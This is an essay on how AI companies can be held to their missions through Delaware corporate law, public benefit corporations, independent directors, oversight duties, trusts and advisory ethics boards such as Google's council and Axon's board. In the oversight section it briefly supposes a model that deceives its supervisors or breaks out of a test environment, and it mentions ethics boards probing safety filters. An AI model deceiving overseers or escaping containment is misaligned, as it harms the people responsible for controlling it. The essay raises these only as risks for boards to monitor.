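# Independent directors, AI ethics boards and purpose trusts: three ways to keep an AI company to its mission

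## How a company can be bound to a mission, and how the bond fails

Some of the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems state a purpose other than profit. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, told future shareholders in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that its purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly, for humanity's "long-term benefit". OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has long described its aim in similar words. A company can adopt such a purpose, or mission, without binding itself to anything. Google printed its motto, "Don't Be Evil", in its prospectus when it went public in 2004. The motto had no legal force, as ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) noted, and critics have since accused the company of abandoning it.

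A company's mission can survive an expensive conflict with profit only if someone has the means to defend it. AI companies have tried three arrangements. Shareholders elect independent directors, who have no material tie to management. Advisory ethics boards are panels, usually of outside experts, that have no binding power. Self-perpetuating trusts or foundations have members who choose their own successors and appoint some or all of the company's directors. How much any of these people can do depends on ordinary company law, and above all on who can dismiss whom.

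### Who controls an American company

American companies follow the law of the state in which they incorporate, and Anthropic and OpenAI both chose Delaware. The basic rules are in the Delaware Code's *Subchapter IV. Directors and Officers*. Shareholders elect a board of directors, which runs the company or supervises those who do. Holders of a majority of the voting shares can normally remove a director without giving a reason. The board appoints the chief executive and can dismiss them. A company's charter, its founding document, can change parts of this scheme, for instance by letting one class of shares elect certain directors.

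In a young company, the most influential shareholders are usually venture capital firms. Fan and Nguyen (2025), in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, describe the usual bargain, in which investors provide money in exchange for board seats and preferred shares that often carry a veto over major corporate actions. Investors who control the board can influence the budget, the hiring and firing of senior managers, and any sale of the business.

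Directors owe fiduciary duties, which are legal duties to act loyally and carefully for those they serve. Courts enforce these duties leniently. *The Delaware Way*, a guide on the state's website, calls the business judgment rule the centerpiece of Delaware corporation law. Under this rule, judges will not second-guess a decision, even one that turns out badly, if most of the directors had no conflicting interest in it and the board acted with due care and in good faith. Courts step in over carelessness only if it amounts to gross negligence, and a company's charter may excuse directors from paying damages for it, though never for disloyalty. Shareholders who dislike an honest decision can replace the board, but they can seldom get a judge to reverse the decision.

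Delaware's judges have held that directors of an ordinary company must seek its long-term value for stockholders and may consider other groups only as a means to that end, according to Greco and Guarnera (2026), in *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties*. The best-known example is a case about craigslist, the classified-advertising site. eBay bought 28.4% of craigslist in 2004, according to Potter Anderson's *eBay Domestic Holdings, Inc. v. Newmark*. The craigslist directors later adopted a "poison pill", a device for keeping a shareholder from enlarging its stake, to protect a culture that rejected making money from most of the site. In 2010 the Delaware Court of Chancery, which hears the state's company disputes, struck down the pill. The court held that directors could not use it to defend a strategy that "openly eschews stockholder wealth maximization", as quoted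 in Skadden's *The eBay Decision* (2010).

Much of the trouble at craigslist arose because its directors openly put their mission ahead of shareholder value. The business judgment rule will usually protect a board that spends heavily on safety and explains the spending as good for the company's long-term value. The board has less latitude when it sells control of the company. Under the *Revlon* doctrine, named after a 1986 case, directors must then seek the best value reasonably available for shareholders, whatever they think of the buyer.

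### The public benefit corporation

Another route is the public benefit corporation (PBC), which Delaware lawmakers first authorized in 2013, according to Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco's *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*. A PBC is a for-profit company whose directors, under the Delaware Code's *Subchapter XV. Public Benefit Corporations*, must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a specific public benefit named in the charter. None of these ranks above the others. Anthropic and OpenAI are both PBCs. In November 2026, The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* described Anthropic as set to become the most valuable PBC. Earlier listed PBCs, such as the eyewear seller Warby Parker and the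 insurer Lemonade, are far smaller.

The duty to balance is weak. A director satisfies it with any informed and disinterested decision, unless it is one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Customers, employees and the general public have no claim on the directors, even where the charter names their welfare as the public benefit. Unless the charter provides otherwise, a director who has no conflict of interest does not act disloyally or in bad faith merely by striking the balance badly. A standard charter clause protecting directors from damages can therefore cover this failure.

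Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance, and they need a minimum holding. In a private company, the plaintiffs must together own at least 2% of the outstanding shares. In a company listed on a national exchange, they must together own at least 2% or shares worth $2 million, whichever is less. The dollar threshold is lower for any listed company worth more than $100 million, so at a valuation of $100 billion, plaintiffs would need $2 billion of shares before a listing and $2 million after it. These thresholds remain current because Delaware's latest changes to its company law affected three other sections, according to Richards, Layton & Finger's *2026 Amendments to the Delaware General Corporation Law* (2026).

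Latsonas (2026), in *The Punctilio of Humanity*, writes that Delaware's attorney general could also sue a PBC that strays from its purpose. The statute's wording weighs against this view, since it bars any action to enforce the balancing requirement unless the plaintiffs hold the required shares. Attorneys general do oversee nonprofits, which gives them some authority over OpenAI through its nonprofit parent.

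For thirteen years no Delaware court ruled on how PBC directors should behave. The Court of Chancery did so on July 29, 2026, in *Drakes Landing v. Tilden Park*, a dispute over MPower Financing, a PBC that lends to international students. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), MPower was short of cash, and two lenders that already held about a quarter of its stock offered new money on terms that could raise their stake to 85%. A committee of three independent directors accepted. Other shareholders sued, arguing that the committee's adviser had made no serious effort to find a better deal.

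In an ordinary company, the *Revlon* doctrine would have governed that complaint, but the court held that PBC directors have no duty to get the highest price and dismissed the suit. The plaintiffs had conceded that the committee was independent and challenged only its attention to shareholders' money. To show that the directors were uninformed, they needed to allege a failure on all three interests. Morrison Foerster observes that, on this reasoning, a director might defeat the claim by showing attention to any one of them. The ruling is weak support for such a broad rule, because the complaint mentioned "public benefit" only once and made no argument about MPower's mission. The court also left open whether it might examine sales of control in a PBC more closely.

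The PBC form permits directors to pursue a mission but does not compel them to. MPower's shareholders wanted more money and lost their case, but a court would show directors the same deference if a shareholder complained that they had sacrificed the mission for money. A PBC's board may hold back a profitable AI model because it is dangerous, or release it and cite the shareholders' interests, and either decision stands if the directors were informed and free of conflicts. The shareholders who have the right to sue over a reckless release also stand to profit from it, although once a company is listed, an advocacy group could gain that right by buying $2 million of its shares.

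*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, reports similar doubts among legal scholars. Some consider the form nearly redundant because the business judgment rule already protects ordinary directors who take account of other groups. A PBC must at least report to its shareholders every two years on its progress, but the board chooses the objectives and how to measure them, and the statute leaves publication and outside certification optional. Greg Curtis, who runs the nonprofit shareholder of the clothing company Patagonia, itself a PBC, told Latsonas that the form can become "greenwashing".

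### What a mission guardian can force

A PBC's shareholders still elect its directors unless the charter gives the choice to someone else. A company that wants more than permission to pursue its mission has to create a mission guardian, a person or body with power over the company to protect that mission, even against investors. The guardian needs hard power, meaning a legally enforceable right to appoint, remove, veto or halt, rather than just a right to advise.

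The power to elect and remove directors has the widest reach, because the board can dismiss the chief executive. A Delaware charter can give this power to the holders of a special class of shares, and then only they can remove their directors without cause. Directors owe their duties to the company once they take office, however, so the guardian can replace them but cannot give them orders.

A veto lets its holder block a particular decision, such as a merger or a change to the charter, but not impose an alternative. A right to halt a release is a narrower veto that covers a single product, and OpenAI's nonprofit parent has a decisive role of this sort in safety and security matters. A guardian that fears a new model but has no right to halt its release must persuade the directors or replace them, which may happen only after the launch.

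None of this is much use to a guardian who hears of a decision too late, so a right to demand information is itself a power, and its exceptions matter. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who advised Anthropic on the design of its trust, explain in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that trustees may request any information reasonably appropriate to the trust's purpose, but the company may withhold some material, such as confidential customer information.

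A guardian whose shares carry votes but no claim on profits may also be unable to sue to enforce a PBC's balancing requirement, because its shares are too few and worth too little to meet the threshold. Such a guardian needs a right to sue written into its own agreements with the company.

### Five ways the bond fails

One of the oldest worries in company law is that managers will use a company for their own ends, at the expense of its mission and often of its shareholders. A chief executive whose bonus depends on a launch date, for example, might tell the board that safety testing is complete when it is not. Delaware courts deal severely with cruder forms of self-interest, such as a director pushing through an unfair deal with his own firm. If most of the board has a conflict, the directors must generally prove that the deal was entirely fair.

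Investor pressure works through money and votes. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gave ABC News the example of Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter. He argued that the directors would have breached their duties by refusing Musk, even if they had thought him the wrong person to police a public forum, because his offer was so far above their advisers' valuation. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales call the wider process "amoral drift". In their model, as the *Harvard Law Review* chapter explains it, a bidder offers a high price for a well-behaved company, planning to raise profits by behaving worse. Each small shareholder knows that one vote will not decide the outcome, feels no responsibility for it, and sells. Boards anticipate this and start behaving worse themselves to keep control. The chapter adds that employees and suppliers with large stakes in future profits can exert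 as much pressure as shareholders.

Under founder dominance, one person or a small group can override everyone else through votes, contracts or personal standing. In *Wagner v. BRP Group, Inc.* (2024), the Delaware Court of Chancery considered a company that needed its founder's written approval before any significant decision about a senior officer. A board in that position cannot dismiss an executive whom the founder wants to keep. The court found the requirement invalid because it took from the directors a power that the law gives them. Delaware lawmakers have since given such arrangements a stronger legal basis in section 122(18) of the Delaware Code, which lets companies make contracts with their stockholders despite the board's general authority.

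A board can do harm without bad motives if none of its members can see the damage a decision will cause. For example, a board of engineers and investors might approve a chatbot for teenagers without thinking to ask anyone who treats adolescents. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, described to ABC News Silicon Valley "echo chambers" whose members sincerely believe that their work is good for humanity.

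Appointing a guardian to protect the mission creates a new risk, which is that the guardian itself fails. It may come under the influence of those it watches (capture), do nothing, or act firmly and be wrong. A trustee who re-elects every director management suggests, year after year, has failed without breaking any rule. Fortune (2026), reporting on a paper by Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School, counted only three companies that had ever installed guardians able to override investors. By its account, one had ended in "spectacular failure", another had "already melted down once", and the third had just filed to go public. Three cases are too few to estimate a failure rate, but they are enough to show that a guardian should not be treated as a safe default.

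### The three mechanisms

Shareholders usually elect independent directors, often from candidates nominated by the sitting board. These directors serve the company and its stockholders. In *Opinion Granting Motion to Dismiss*, a ruling in a suit against Meta's directors, Laster (2024) interpreted this to mean the stockholders of the particular company that the director serves. In a public benefit corporation (PBC), directors must also weigh the public benefit and the people the company affects. A lone independent director has only one vote, but a majority of the board can make the company do almost anything within its power, including dismiss the chief executive.

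A company picks the members of its advisory ethics board, writes their terms of reference and can ordinarily disband the board. The members do not owe a director's fiduciary duty. Delaware law allows only directors to sit on a committee that exercises the powers of the board of directors, so a panel of outsiders cannot be such a committee. The members cannot force the company to follow their advice, though they can publish it if their terms allow, and they can resign.

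In a self-perpetuating purpose trust, the company typically chooses the first trustees, who then choose their successors. The trust has no named beneficiaries, so its trustees serve a stated purpose. What they can make the company do depends on the trust's documents and the company's charter. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect and remove a majority of the company's directors. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit corporation rather than a trust, appoints and removes the directors of OpenAI's for-profit company. The governing documents may also contain an override, a rule that lets shareholders, founders or employees overrule or remove the body that guards the mission.

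## The case for independent directors elected by shareholders

An AI company's largest decisions go through its board of directors, which can also dismiss the chief executive, as OpenAI's board did in 2023 before reinstating him five days later. An independent director therefore has more influence than any outside adviser. Suppose she hears that managers cut short the safety tests on a new model. Delaware law lets her inspect the company's records for any purpose reasonably related to her job. She can read the results, question the people who ran the tests, and propose a delay when the board meets with the executives who want to launch.

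Directors also answer to the courts for breaches of their fiduciary duties and to the shareholders who elect them. Contests for board seats are rare, but the possibility gives directors a reason to stay attentive.

Even a trust or foundation works mainly through the directors it chooses, so rules that keep directors honest and well informed matter regardless of who picks them.

Those rules were mainly meant to curb self-interested management. After accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which led listed companies to fill their audit committees entirely with independent directors. The stock exchanges soon required most listed companies to have independent majorities on their boards. An executive who inflates profits or overpays himself harms the shareholders, who therefore want the directors they elect to catch him.

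Protecting a mission differs from protecting shareholders, who may gain when a company neglects its mission. A director with no ties to management can honestly conclude that a risky but lucrative launch is good for the company and vote for it. In a public benefit corporation (PBC), she is also allowed to vote against it, but she then has to answer to shareholders who wanted the money.

### Who counts as independent

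The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) and Nasdaq each begin their definition of independence with a list of disqualifying ties. A director is not independent if they worked for the company in the past three years or received more than $120,000 from it in a year for anything other than board service. The exchanges also look at business between the company and a director's employer. Securities Lawyer 101's *When is a NYSE and NASDAQ Director independent?* gives the limit as the greater of $1 million or 2% of the employer's revenue for the NYSE, and the greater of $200,000 or 5% of the recipient's revenue for Nasdaq.

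Percentage limits like these allow very large payments when the other company is very large. An AI developer might buy computing power from a cloud provider with revenue of $100 billion. An executive of that provider could pass the NYSE's numerical test as long as the purchases stayed below $2 billion a year, and Nasdaq's as long as they stayed below $5 billion. The developer's board would still have to decide that she had no material relationship with the company. Neither exchange disqualifies a director just for owning shares, since the aim is independence from management. A venture capitalist whose fund holds billions of dollars of the company's stock can therefore qualify.

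Delaware's judges have traditionally asked more broadly whether a particular director could judge a particular person's conduct impartially. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), a case about the ice-cream maker Blue Bell, the Delaware Supreme Court doubted one director's independence because of his history with the chief executive's family. According to the case-summary site Midpage, the director had spent decades at the company and owed his rise to the family. A community fundraising campaign had also led to a building being named after him.

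Delaware lawmakers narrowed this inquiry in March 2025 with Senate Bill 21 (SB 21). If the board of a listed company finds that a director meets the exchange's independence rules, courts must now presume that she is disinterested in any transaction to which she is not a party. A shareholder can rebut the presumption only with "substantial and particularized facts" about a material interest or relationship.

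SB 21 also made it easier to protect deals with a controlling shareholder from legal challenge. As *Rutledge v. Clearway Energy Group LLC* (2026) explains, a 2024 ruling had subjected such deals to a strict review for fairness unless an independent committee and a majority of the other shareholders had both approved them. Either approval is now enough, except when the controller is taking the company private. The new law counts as a controlling shareholder anyone with a majority of the votes or the right to choose a majority of the directors, as well as some holders of at least a third of the votes who have power over management. That wording could cover a trust that elects most of a company's board. In *Rutledge*, the Delaware Supreme Court upheld SB 21 against a claim that it violated the state's constitution.

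Vice Chancellor Will (2026) gave the first judicial reading of the new presumption in *Ayers v. Foley*. Fidelity National Financial, a title insurer, had granted its founder and chairman, William Foley, $50 million in shares. To sue on the company's behalf without first asking the board to act, a shareholder had to show that at least half of the directors could not consider the claim fairly. Nine of the eleven directors met the NYSE's independence rules, and the shareholder failed to overcome the presumption for enough of them. Simmerman, Sorrels and Cramer (2026), in *Delaware Court of Chancery Interprets New Section 144 and Applies Heightened Presumption*, list the ties that Will found too weak, including shared board seats and overlapping investments with Foley. She let a claim over the directors' own pay proceed because the committee members who approved that pay had an obvious interest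 in it.

Debevoise's *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Significant Ruling on Amended Section 144* (2026) sets out the allegations in a harder case that reached the same court in August 2026. The chief executive of Whole Earth Brands leaked confidential information to his father's company, which then bid for the business. After the board discovered the leak, he refused to sign a confidentiality undertaking and eventually resigned as chief executive, but he remained a director, regained access to confidential papers and went on leaking. The court held that the board's approval of the sale might have been grossly negligent, and it refused at that stage to apply SB 21's protections. It still dismissed the claims against most of the directors, because the company's charter protected them from damages for carelessness. It also accepted as independent a director who had earned more than $12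 million over about ten years working for someone with an interest in the deal.

These rulings matter for AI companies because AI founders and investors often know one another well. Fan and Nguyen describe venture capital as a tight-knit community. Once an AI company is listed, its directors can share investments and board seats with the founder and still have a good chance of keeping the presumption of independence. The law also has no test for whether a director depends on the AI industry's success or shares the industry's assumptions about risk.

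### The duty to watch for danger

A director can be independent and never ask about safety. Delaware law addresses this through the duty of oversight, which dates from the Court of Chancery's 1996 decision in *Caremark*. The case arose after a health-care company paid about $250 million over illegal payments to doctors. The court wrote that directors must make a good-faith effort to set up a system that brings legal violations to their attention. The Delaware Supreme Court later treated a bad-faith failure to do so as a breach of loyalty, which a charter cannot excuse.

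Directors can breach the duty by making no real effort to create a reporting system, or by consciously ignoring the reports from an existing one. *Delaware Supreme Court Says Plaintiff Pled Viable Caremark Claim* (2019) explains that in both cases shareholders must show bad faith, meaning that the directors knew they were not doing their job. For an AI company, *Caremark* would require at least that the board have a way to learn of possible lawbreaking. Training data is an obvious subject for such reports, since Fan and Nguyen count more than thirty copyright suits against the developers of large AI models.

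*Marchand* applied the duty to a company's central safety risk. Blue Bell made only ice cream, and a listeria outbreak in its plants killed three people. Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019) quotes the court's description of food safety as "intrinsically critical" to the business. The board had no committee on food safety, no regular process for management to report on it and no schedule for discussing it, according to the legal-news site JD Supra. Managers had received test reports showing listeria in some plants, but Skadden (2019) notes that the board's minutes recorded no discussion of them. Blue Bell argued that it met federal food-safety requirements, but the court replied that this did not show that the board itself was monitoring food safety.

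The nearest equivalent at an AI company would be a test showing that a model can help a novice build a weapon, or that it deceives the people supervising it. Under *Marchand*, the directors should have a process for receiving such results, discuss them regularly, and record the discussions in minutes. If the board had made no effort to learn the results, the fact that the company's engineers knew them would not protect it.

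The third case concerned two Boeing 737 MAX crashes that killed 346 people within five months. Shareholders alleged that Boeing's directors had no adequate system for reporting on airplane safety and had ignored a "red flag" (Mondaq, 2021). In 2021 the Court of Chancery let the case proceed, even though it called such claims "possibly the most difficult theory in corporate law". JD Supra reports that the court cited allegations about the board's misplaced focus on rapid production. The directors settled for $237.5 million. They had needed to ask about safety themselves, even though Boeing had a large engineering staff and a federal regulator.

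*Boeing* would matter most to an AI board after something had gone wrong. If a company's model contributed to a death or broke out of a test environment, the directors would need to find out why and decide what to do. They could not safely treat the event as a public-relations problem or rely on assurances from the executives whose work was in question. A board that heard regularly about launch dates and revenue but never about safety would be in a similar position to Boeing's.

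The duty has large gaps. Courts look for a good-faith attempt and do not judge how well the board's system worked, as WilmerHale's *Sounding the Bell for Proactive Risk Oversight* (2019) points out. A board that studies a frightening test result and then approves the release has probably met its obligation. Courts have also been much more willing to apply the duty to breaches of law than to ordinary business risks. Food and aircraft makers work under detailed safety rules, but many dangers that worry AI researchers fall under no specific legal standard.

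*The Law of the Corporation as AI Law* (2026), a presentation to a conference in Hamburg, offers one way to close this second gap. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for addictive designs that had harmed a teenage user, and awarded $4.2 million against Meta and $1.8 million against YouTube. The presentation argues that such a verdict makes product safety a legal risk that a board must monitor. It applies the same reasoning to *Raine v. OpenAI*, a suit alleging that features of OpenAI's GPT-4o model fostered psychological dependency. According to the presentation, OpenAI overrode a safety team's request for more testing time in order to launch before a competitor.

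The argument is plausible, but it extends the existing cases. If managers overruled a safety team without telling the board, *Marchand* would be the closer precedent, and a court would ask whether the directors had tried to set up a way to hear about such disputes. If the directors knew, *Boeing* would be closer. Either claim would depend on harm that had already cost the company money, because shareholders sue on the company's behalf to recover its losses. If a catastrophe mainly harmed outsiders and no court held the company responsible, shareholders would have little to recover. Even a large recovery may not cost the directors themselves anything, since insurers may pay it, as they did in the Boeing settlement.

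### What the studies measured

Economists have studied the effects of independent directors for decades, with mixed results. In *The Non-Correlation Between Board Independence and Long-Term Firm Performance*, Sanjai Bhagat and Bernard Black (2002) studied more than 900 large American companies. They scored each board as the proportion of independent directors minus the proportion of company insiders, then compared the scores with profitability, stock returns and other measures over several years. Companies with poor profits tended to add independent directors, but companies whose boards were more independent did no better afterwards.

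Such a comparison cannot easily separate cause from effect, because companies choose their own boards. *The Value of Independent Directors* (Bang Dang Nguyen and Kasper Meisner Nielsen, 2010) addresses this problem by studying sudden deaths, which companies do not choose. When an independent director died suddenly, the company's share price fell by an average of 0.85%, or $85 million for a company worth $10 billion. The size of the fall depended partly on how independent the director was and on the makeup of the board, which suggests that investors valued more than the individual's skill. The study measures only what investors expected to lose, so it does not show what the directors had actually prevented.

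In *When Are Outside Directors Effective?*, Ran Duchin, John Matsusaka and Oguzhan Ozbas (2010) studied the reforms after Enron that forced some companies to add outside directors, while others already complied. By comparing the two groups, the economists estimated the effect of outsiders whom a company had not freely decided to appoint. They found little effect on average, but performance improved where outsiders could easily learn about the business and worsened where information was hard to get. They judged how hard it was to get by signs such as how many stock analysts followed a company and how accurately those analysts forecast its profits.

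That last result is the most relevant to AI. A developer's most important facts may be unpublished test results that only a few specialists can interpret. An outside director would depend heavily on the executives she is supposed to supervise. Listing may make such companies easier to understand financially, since more analysts will follow them, but analysts study revenue and costs much more closely than a model's dangerous abilities.

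All three studies measure value to shareholders, not whether a company kept to its mission. If a board raised the share price by abandoning a costly safety promise, that would look like a success in each of them. The studies offer some support for independent directors as protection against bad management, but no direct evidence on whether they protect a mission from investors.

### Three AI companies without a mission guardian

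Alphabet, Google's parent company, has a board with an independent majority. In 2018, after employees protested against a military contract, Google published AI principles that listed uses it would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violated international norms. Google removed the list in February 2025. Two executives, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, announced the new principles and argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments should work together on national security.

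Google had never put the list in Alphabet's charter, so the directors had no specific duty to preserve it, and the business judgment rule would ordinarily protect a decision to drop it. Alphabet is an imperfect test of shareholder democracy because its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold about half of the votes. The episode does not show that an ordinary board makes a company indifferent to safety. *The Law of the Corporation as AI Law* notes that Alphabet consulted more than 50 outside experts before releasing AlphaFold 3, a model of biological molecules, and kept it on a controlled server. But Alphabet was as free to abandon that practice as to change its principles.

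Founder control is more complete at Meta. Mark Zuckerberg, its founder and chief executive, owns a much smaller part of the company than his roughly 60% of the votes would suggest, because most of his shares carry ten votes each. Other shareholders have repeatedly proposed equal voting rights, but his votes alone can defeat the proposals. Meta's independent directors have the usual legal powers, including the power to dismiss him, but he could respond by replacing them. Their independence can still be useful in a dispute over his pay or a deal between him and the company, because courts look closely at who approved it. It offers much less protection when he and the directors disagree about a product.

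xAI, which Elon Musk founded in 2023, began as a Nevada PBC and gave up that status after about a year. That same year, Musk sued OpenAI for departing from its charitable purpose. In spring 2025, an article by Fan and Nguyen still grouped xAI with OpenAI and Anthropic as companies whose unusual structures reflected concern about safety. A company can give up PBC status with its shareholders' consent, so the status does little to bind a founder who controls the vote. xAI had no separate guardian whose agreement Musk needed.

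### A safety committee required by law

Fan and Nguyen would keep the ordinary board and add expertise to it. They propose that state company law require every AI startup to have an AI safety committee of three independent directors, all experts in AI safety. The members would come from universities, AI laboratories and other companies. The trade association for American venture capital could keep a public list of candidates.

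Fan and Nguyen model their safety committee on the audit committee, whose members focus on a subject that managers might prefer to hide. The safety committee would consult experts inside and outside the company and recommend a compliance framework to the full board. It would also require regular audits and set up a way to hold managers to the framework. Fan and Nguyen argue that existing regulation does not fill this role. They also cite the departure of several safety researchers from OpenAI, including Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike in May 2024, as evidence that its combination of a nonprofit and a for-profit company was not working.

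The proposal would strengthen the duty of oversight. Blue Bell's directors could say that nobody had told them about the listeria. That defense would be hard to sustain if a committee of specialists had a duty to report to the board, and if the board ignored the committee's written warnings, shareholders would have much better evidence of bad faith. The proposal would also address the problem that Duchin and his colleagues found, since experts can interpret technical information more easily than a retired banker can.

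Fan and Nguyen concede that the committee would cost startups money they need to build their models, but argue that safety is important enough to justify the expense. Investors may worry more about the committee's effect on control, because a young company's board often has only three to five members and three safety experts could form a majority. At a large company they would be a minority, and since the proposal gives the committee no veto over a release, the other directors could vote against its advice.

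Finding suitable members would also be difficult. People who understand the most advanced models have often worked for the companies that build them, and may own shares in one or hope to return. A list kept by the investors' trade association would not reassure people worried about investor pressure. Companies could also escape the rule unless many states adopted it. Fidelity National Financial moved its legal home from Delaware to Nevada the day after the shareholder in *Ayers* filed suit.

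The committee would not change the directors' loyalties. Fan and Nguyen describe it as making safety a priority "for the benefit of the shareholders", who would still elect its members and could replace them. The committee would mainly add knowledge, some of which a company can get without giving anyone a seat on the board. Experts who do not want a director's legal duties, or whom investors would never elect, may still be willing to advise.

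## The case for advisory ethics boards

A company can set up an advisory ethics board quickly, without amending its charter or holding a shareholder vote. On August 28, 2026, OpenAI began training an internal model that soon resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems in mathematics. By September 21, the company had an outside panel to guide how it reviews and announces such results, as OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* describes.

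Outside advisers are most useful on subjects the board doesn't know well. A board of engineers and investors, for example, may know little about teenagers. OpenAI's Expert Council on Well-Being and AI has eight members from fields such as psychology, psychiatry and human-computer interaction, according to *OpenAI forms AI, well-being council* in Becker's Behavioral Health.

Advisers can also give early warning, while a product is still easy to change. Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, showed its AI ethics board products it was only considering building. In the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), nine former members wrote that this let them inform lawmakers and the public about what might be coming. They had also pressed Axon to treat communities, rather than the police, as its ultimate customers, and Axon responded by creating a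 coalition of community leaders to comment on its products. People the police stop and search do not buy body cameras, so Axon would not have heard from them through sales.

If a company ignores its advisers, they can resign in public, and they usually have little to lose. Axon paid members $5,000 a year plus $5,000 for each meeting they attended (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023, *How to design an AI ethics board*). With two regular meetings a year, a member who left gave up about $15,000 a year, far less than many executives would forfeit in unvested shares. When advisers resign publicly, employees, customers and lawmakers learn of a dispute that might otherwise stay private, but the company also loses the people who would have examined its next product.

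An advisory board can do much less when managers understand its advice and reject it. If executives know that a feature may harm teenagers and want the revenue anyway, a better explanation of the harm will not stop them.

### Five design choices

How much an ethics board can achieve depends partly on its design. Schuett and colleagues divide that design into five choices: responsibilities, legal structure, membership, decision-making and resources. They focus mainly on severe harm to large numbers of people, including unlikely harm. They reason from a handful of existing boards and do not measure results.

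An ethics board can advise the directors on strategy, such as how much research to devote to safety, whether to work with the military or which investors to accept. The directors are more likely to act on this advice if they care about risk and the ethics board can speak to them directly, ideally to a risk committee.

An ethics board can also oversee model releases. It might review individual models or write general rules, such as requiring the company to offer powerful models only through an interface where it can check who its customers are, or to release a smaller version first, as OpenAI did with its GPT-2 language model. Schuett and colleagues consider release decisions among the most important points for reducing risk, but say that the board's effect there depends on its expertise, its resources and whether its decisions bind the company.

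In a risk assessment, board members can point out hazards that the staff missed, try to get around a safety filter or commission an outside audit. However, the company's own teams may check less carefully because they expect the board to catch their mistakes. The board can also review the company's general risk procedures. This is most useful where no internal audit team already does so, but it takes time and skills that few part-time ethicists have.

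An ethics board can also interpret the company's principles. If a company has promised to be "socially beneficial", the board can decide whether releasing an easily misused model would break that promise. Its interpretation has more force if the principles are public, because outsiders can then hold the company to them. The board can also be a contact point for whistleblowers. If an engineer found a severe safety flaw in a model and the head of research threatened to fire anyone who spoke up, the engineer could tell the ethics board, which could take the matter to the directors. Schuett and colleagues find this role very promising, but warn that it could easily make things worse.

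An internal ethics board consists of employees, who hear about problems sooner and understand how the company works. But senior managers can disband the board, and members who recommend unwelcome measures risk their careers. An external board is a separate organization with a contract. It can be more independent, but it depends on the company for information. The contract can oblige the company to follow the board's decisions, though Schuett and colleagues expect few companies to agree to this. Members of either kind of board can sit in on research meetings, which partly makes up for a lack of inside knowledge.

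The choice of the first members can decide whether the board survives, so Schuett and colleagues often favor a special committee with the time and expertise to choose them. If the members then choose their own successors, the company cannot slowly change the board's direction through appointments. Removing a member should require a special majority and a serious reason, and disagreement over the substance of a decision should never count as one. Most of the boards they list have between 10 and 20 members. Part-time members are easier to recruit, but someone who gives an hour or two a week cannot examine a complicated model properly.

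An ethics board that needs a very large majority or quorum will often fail to act, and one that can meet only at the company's invitation cannot respond to a sudden launch. It matters more whether the board's decisions bind the company. A contract can make an external board's decisions binding, perhaps with penalties, although the worst legal consequence of defying the board is liability for breach of contract. An internal board can hardly ever bind the company, so it has to rely on persuasion and on the threat of publicity, resignations or employee protests.

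A company that pays its ethics board directly can use the money as leverage, but it has less leverage if it funds a trust to pay the board several years in advance. The board's access to information is harder to protect. Managers can withhold a test result, delay it or bury it in a long document. Members can ask trusted employees to check what managers tell them, but this takes time, and whistleblowers may be too negative, just as managers are too positive.

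Schuett and colleagues regard an ethics board as an extra "layer of defense" that mostly supports or duplicates other safeguards. They do not claim that any combination of these choices makes a board sufficient. Duplication can be worthwhile when a mistake could kill people, but it requires the company to have other safeguards in the first place.

### Google's council

Google's Advanced Technology External Advisory Council failed over its membership before it held a meeting. *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (Walker, 2019) named eight members on March 26, 2019, including a behavioral economist, a philosopher, a former deputy secretary of state and an expert on unmanned vehicles. They were to meet four times that year to consider hard questions under Google's AI principles, such as facial recognition. Google planned to publish a summary of their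 discussions but did not commit to following their advice.

One of the council's eight members was Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research group. On April 1, Google employees published a letter demanding her removal over views they called "vocally anti-trans, anti-LGBTQ, and anti-immigrant" (Kowitt, 2019). Nearly 2,500 employees and more than 300 outside experts and advocates signed it, according to Common Dreams (2019). The economist Alessandro Acquisti had meanwhile announced on Twitter that he would not serve. On April 4, nine days after the launch, Google added a note to its original announcement saying it was ending the council.

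Joanna Bryson, an AI researcher and one of the council's eight members, thought the public had lost something. In *What we lost when we lost Google ATEAC* (2019), she wrote that the members were going to spend a whole day testing Google's draft policy on facial recognition. She wanted to ask whether the policy also covered other ways of identifying people, such as posture or the sound of a laugh. Google had told her that it chose people who were forceful and critical but could also listen. She added that nobody had ever meant the council to have executive control of the company.

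A selection committee that consulted employees would probably have learned of the objections to James in time. It might also have chosen a safer and less varied group, which would have defeated part of the purpose Bryson describes. The employees had a serious point, since a panel that advises on unfair treatment by AI needs some trust from the people who fear that treatment. Google could end the experiment with a short note because no contract or charter protected the members' positions.

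### Axon and the school drone

Axon's board lasted about three years and had some success. In 2019 it advised against putting facial recognition on police body cameras, and Axon announced that it would not do so, as the Policing Project's *Axon Ethics Board Members Resign Over Company’s Plan to Build Taser-Equipped Drones* recounts. Axon also withdrew a tool for collecting data from social media after the board objected, and supported legislation to control license-plate readers. The facial-recognition decision meant giving up a feature Axon could have sold to police departments. But in December 2025, more than three years after most of the board had left, police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon cameras that compare faces with a watch list.

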